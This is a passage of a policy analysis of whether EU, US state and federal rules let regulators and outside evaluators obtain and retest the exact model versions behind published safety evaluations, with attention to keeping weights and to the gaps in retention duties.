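The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. Samwald and colleagues suggest several ways to show this, such as having third parties successfully rerun the evaluations or giving the AI Office the test data, test code and details of the computing environment. They don't mention keeping the tested weights, so the AI Office could receive all the suggested material and still lack the model it needs to rerun the test.

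### Ten years of documents and no duty to keep weights

Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, signatories must keep certain documents for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. These describe the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, its safeguards, and the evaluations and their results.

Signatories must also send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time they release the model. It must explain how scores compare across versions and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples later. From the report, it should be able to tell when a developer has tested one checkpoint and released another, as OpenAI did with parts of its o1 evaluation. The AI Office could also use the samples to check some of the grading, but five would be too few to estimate a refusal rate well. If M-1 refused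 91% of requests, there would be a 62% chance that all five samples were refusals.

The safety chapter, Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 contain no duty to keep the weights of any version, and the rest of the AI Act does not appear to contain one either. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation describing their models and to keep that documentation up to date.

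The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. A developer with dozens of old checkpoints could therefore reduce its security work by deleting them.

Under another security rule in the Code, signatories should keep an internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. With employee-level access, the Commission could use the registry to find surviving checkpoints that the developer had not mentioned. The Code doesn't require the registry to list deleted versions.

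Samwald and colleagues recognise the same problem with records of serious incidents. They point out that information may be lost or overwritten before the company knows an incident has happened, so companies must start recording it beforehand. That is also a good reason to keep tested checkpoints, but the Code's five-year retention rule for incidents covers only documentation.

The Commission may also need the evidence for much longer than a model stays in service. It can fine a company for conduct up to five years old. A request for access restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court case pauses the period. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 in breach of the Act, retires it in March 2028 and deletes the weights that June. In December 2031 the Commission could still fine the developer, and the documents should still exist until at least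 January 2037, but the Commission could no longer test the model.

The Commission might be able to order a developer to preserve a checkpoint. The regulation allows interim measures in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. Its example is keeping a model off the market, but the wording is broad enough that a preservation order might qualify. The Commission would need to suspect a problem first, and developers may delete their spare checkpoints long before then.

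A company could also delete tested versions of a model before the AI Office requests access to them. Under Article 92, the AI Office may first discuss the company's internal testing with it. This could make the later request more precise, but it would also warn the company, and Article 92 does not expressly forbid deletion in the meantime. The AI Office would be wise to use its first letter to ask the company to preserve all tested versions, even if it couldn't be sure of enforcing that.

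### Four test cases

The table applies the rules to four versions that an investigator might want.

| Version | The Commission, under Article 92 | Outside evaluators, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Current public model | Yes, including weights and servers | Yes, if it is the most capable version and not exempt |
| Stored helpful-only version | Very probably | Yes, if it matches that version and is not exempt |
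| Near-final checkpoint deleted before the request | No, only documents and saved answers | No |
| Retired model | Probably, if the weights survive | Not under the post-release rules |

**The current public model** is the simplest case. The Commission can test it without being logged and can examine the machines that run it. But the developer may have changed a classifier or the system prompt since its own tests. The Commission would then also need the earlier files, which it could get only if the developer had kept them.

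The Commission should also be able to obtain a stored helpful-only version, since the developer's own staff used it. The developer's best objection would be that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and companies never put their helpful-only versions on the market. This objection looks weak, because the Commission would be using that version to find out what the public model could do without its refusals. The regulation requires access to all the elements of a model that the evaluation needs, and the Code, which most leading Western developers have signed, counts such versions as part of the model.

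Published results can come from a near-final checkpoint rather than the released model, as the arena results in OpenAI's o3-mini card did. No one can test such a checkpoint once it has been deleted. If a developer deleted it before the Commission requested access, the Commission would find it hard to fine the developer for failing to provide it. A developer that deleted it after the request would risk a fine for failing to give access. In either case, the Commission could still test the released model and any similar checkpoints that remained. Those tests would help it judge the product, but they would not establish whether the developer had reported the original score correctly.

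Access to a retired model depends on what the developer chose to store. Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not restrict the Commission's evaluations to models on sale, and the five-year period for fines suggests that the Commission can examine past conduct. The Commission could more easily justify evaluating a retired model to check compliance than to investigate systemic risk. It would be harder to argue that the model still creates such a risk unless the company was using it internally or someone had stolen it.

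The developer would have to load the retired model onto suitable chips and make it run fast enough for the evaluation. This is more likely to be possible for Claude because Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models. OpenAI and Google make no comparable promise in their retirement policies, so whether the Commission can use its legal right to examine their old models could depend on each company's undisclosed decision about keeping the weights.

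### State laws in the United States

California passed the first of the state laws, SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. It requires advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, creates a system for reporting critical incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. None of these duties lets the state run a model. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included third-party audits, which the final law left out.

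New York came closer to dealing with replication in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers, where reasonably possible, to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that developers had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The National Law Review reports that the rule remained in the statute the governor signed.

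The legislature then replaced the whole article. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, the governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains no rule on replicable test records in its new transparency requirements. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They don't have to identify the version of the model they tested. If they redact a published document, they must keep the redacted information for five years.

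The original rule would have been useful but not enough. Under it, a university group could have learned exactly which requests M-1 received, and which system prompt and grader were used, without having access to M-1.

Under the new law, giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can share a helpful-only version with testers without first publishing a transparency report on it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knowingly presented a weak checkpoint's score as the released model's might break this rule, but the state would probably have to prove the violation from documents and witnesses.

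New York's new enforcement office might be able to add requirements. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes an office within the Department of Financial Services that is funded by developer fees and can issue rules. It is uncertain whether the office could use this authority to bring back requirements for detailed test records.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely following the California and New York laws, with independent audits as one of its main additions. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor must receive all materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, that are reasonably necessary to check whether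 the developer is meeting the law's framework requirements.

An auditor could argue that these materials include a model. If a developer promised in its framework to test a helpful-only version, the auditor might want to run that version to check whether the reported score was plausible. The developer could reply that its test logs were enough to show that it had kept its promise. The developer may have the better case, because "materials" sounds more like files and records than access to a running system, and the audit concerns compliance with a framework.

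Illinois also has a retention rule, but DLA Piper (2026) describes it as covering the unredacted audit reports, which developers must keep while they deploy the model and for five years afterward. The table compares the four systems.

| Law | What outsiders can obtain | What developers must keep |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Regulation 2026/1755 | Documents, and for the Commission any existing version it needs | Technical documents, for at least ten years under the Code |
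| California, SB 53 | Published frameworks, reports and incident notices | Unredacted information, for five years |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Much the same | Unredacted information, for five years |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus an auditor's access to necessary materials | Unredacted audit reports, for deployment plus five years |

### Federal proposals

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger power in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and, on request, provide material that could include code, training data and weights. They could not deploy a system without complying. This would let the government examine a version before release, when the tested checkpoint is most likely to still exist. A right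 to request weights would not by itself require a developer to keep them for a later dispute.

More recent proposals rely on both government and private examiners. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license independent verification organisations, which developers would hire as auditors.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give the government a larger role. Federal examiners would test each covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the start. Private verifiers could take over some of this work once there were enough good ones, but the government would always do a share of the examinations itself, partly to preserve its ability to reproduce the verifiers' work.

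To reproduce a verifier's test, a regulator would need the version that the verifier used. If a private firm examined a release candidate in March and the government wanted to check the result in October, the developer might have moved on to another checkpoint. The blueprint doesn't require developers to keep tested models. A fairly easy fix would be for verifiers under government supervision to record a hash of each model they test, and for the developer to keep that version until the regulator finishes its review.

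### Voluntary access

So far, government testers have mostly depended on companies' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Both have also worked with Britain's AISI. Under these arrangements, testers have had access to versions that the public never gets, such as models with safeguards disabled.

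Voluntary cooperation has two advantages over Article 92. Testers can start before release without justifying an investigation, and the company's engineers have a reason to help them set up the tests properly. But the company decides what to share and can stop sharing it. A tester who finds something embarrassing may worry about getting access to the next model. An agreement to test a checkpoint before release also doesn't ensure that anyone can return to it a year later.

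Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, a developer that wants to launch a product may feel it has little choice but to cooperate. Outsiders would still not know which version officials had examined or what result they required.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators present during testing could see which checkpoint produced each result and record its hash, which evaluators who arrive later can't do. This would be one of the best ways to prevent a company from substituting a different model, if the evaluators could see every tested version and report problems without the company's approval. The pledges are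 not laws, and either company could withdraw its own.

### Industry's objections

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, sets out many of the objections to compulsory access. It responds to an early draft of the Code, which called for "non-restrictive" access for external evaluators. According to the paper, this went far beyond normal practice, in which companies give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It recommends bug bounties, outside research and responsible disclosure instead.

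The final Code calls for "adequate" access and lets companies apply different criteria and security measures to evaluators who receive the least-safeguarded versions, which answers part of the objection. The suggested alternatives would not help with the tested version, because a bug bounty normally covers the public product and can't show whether a helpful-only model's score was correct.

Security is the most serious concern with the Commission's powers. Each person with employee-level access creates another possible route for theft, and if the developer has to turn off its logs, it may not notice when someone steals an account. Experts must maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission can dismiss those who do not protect that information. Those rules reduce the risk, but a well-run public body can still make mistakes, as AISI's incident in July 2026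 showed. The Commission could reduce the risk further by working on the developer's premises and keeping its own secure logs, which would let someone investigate a break-in without showing the developer the test questions.

Companies also object that the powers are disproportionate. The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) drew attention to the breadth of access and the tight limits on companies' responses in the draft regulation that the Commission published in March 2026. The final version raised the minimum time for companies to answer preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, but kept the access to weights and hosting infrastructure.

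The main protection against excessive demands is that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A refusal test on the public product, for example, should not require a copy of the weights. For compliance checks, the Commission must also have found the available information insufficient. A company can ask for more time if it gives reasons, but the regulation sets no minimum period for granting access. These limits are reasonable, but their effect will depend on how the Commission applies them and whether companies challenge it in court.

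In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit federal examinations to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This would spare most universities and start-ups. The group would also exempt disclosures to the government containing trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests.

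The third objection concerns money and staff time. According to the industry paper, frequent reports and detailed requirements take engineers away from safety work. The final Code still requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed or the company will release a better one within a month. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation specifies who pays for the computing power and staff time in an evaluation. The expense may be modest for a current model, which the developer already runs, but engineers might need weeks to get a retired one working again.

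A duty to keep the weights would add little to storage costs. The Code already requires developers to keep documents for ten years, and storing ten checkpoints for that long would cost about $55,000 at the rate used earlier for escrow. Protecting them from theft would probably cost more. But the Code's security duties stop applying to a model once anyone can download a more capable one, so the most expensive protection might be necessary for only part of the ten years.
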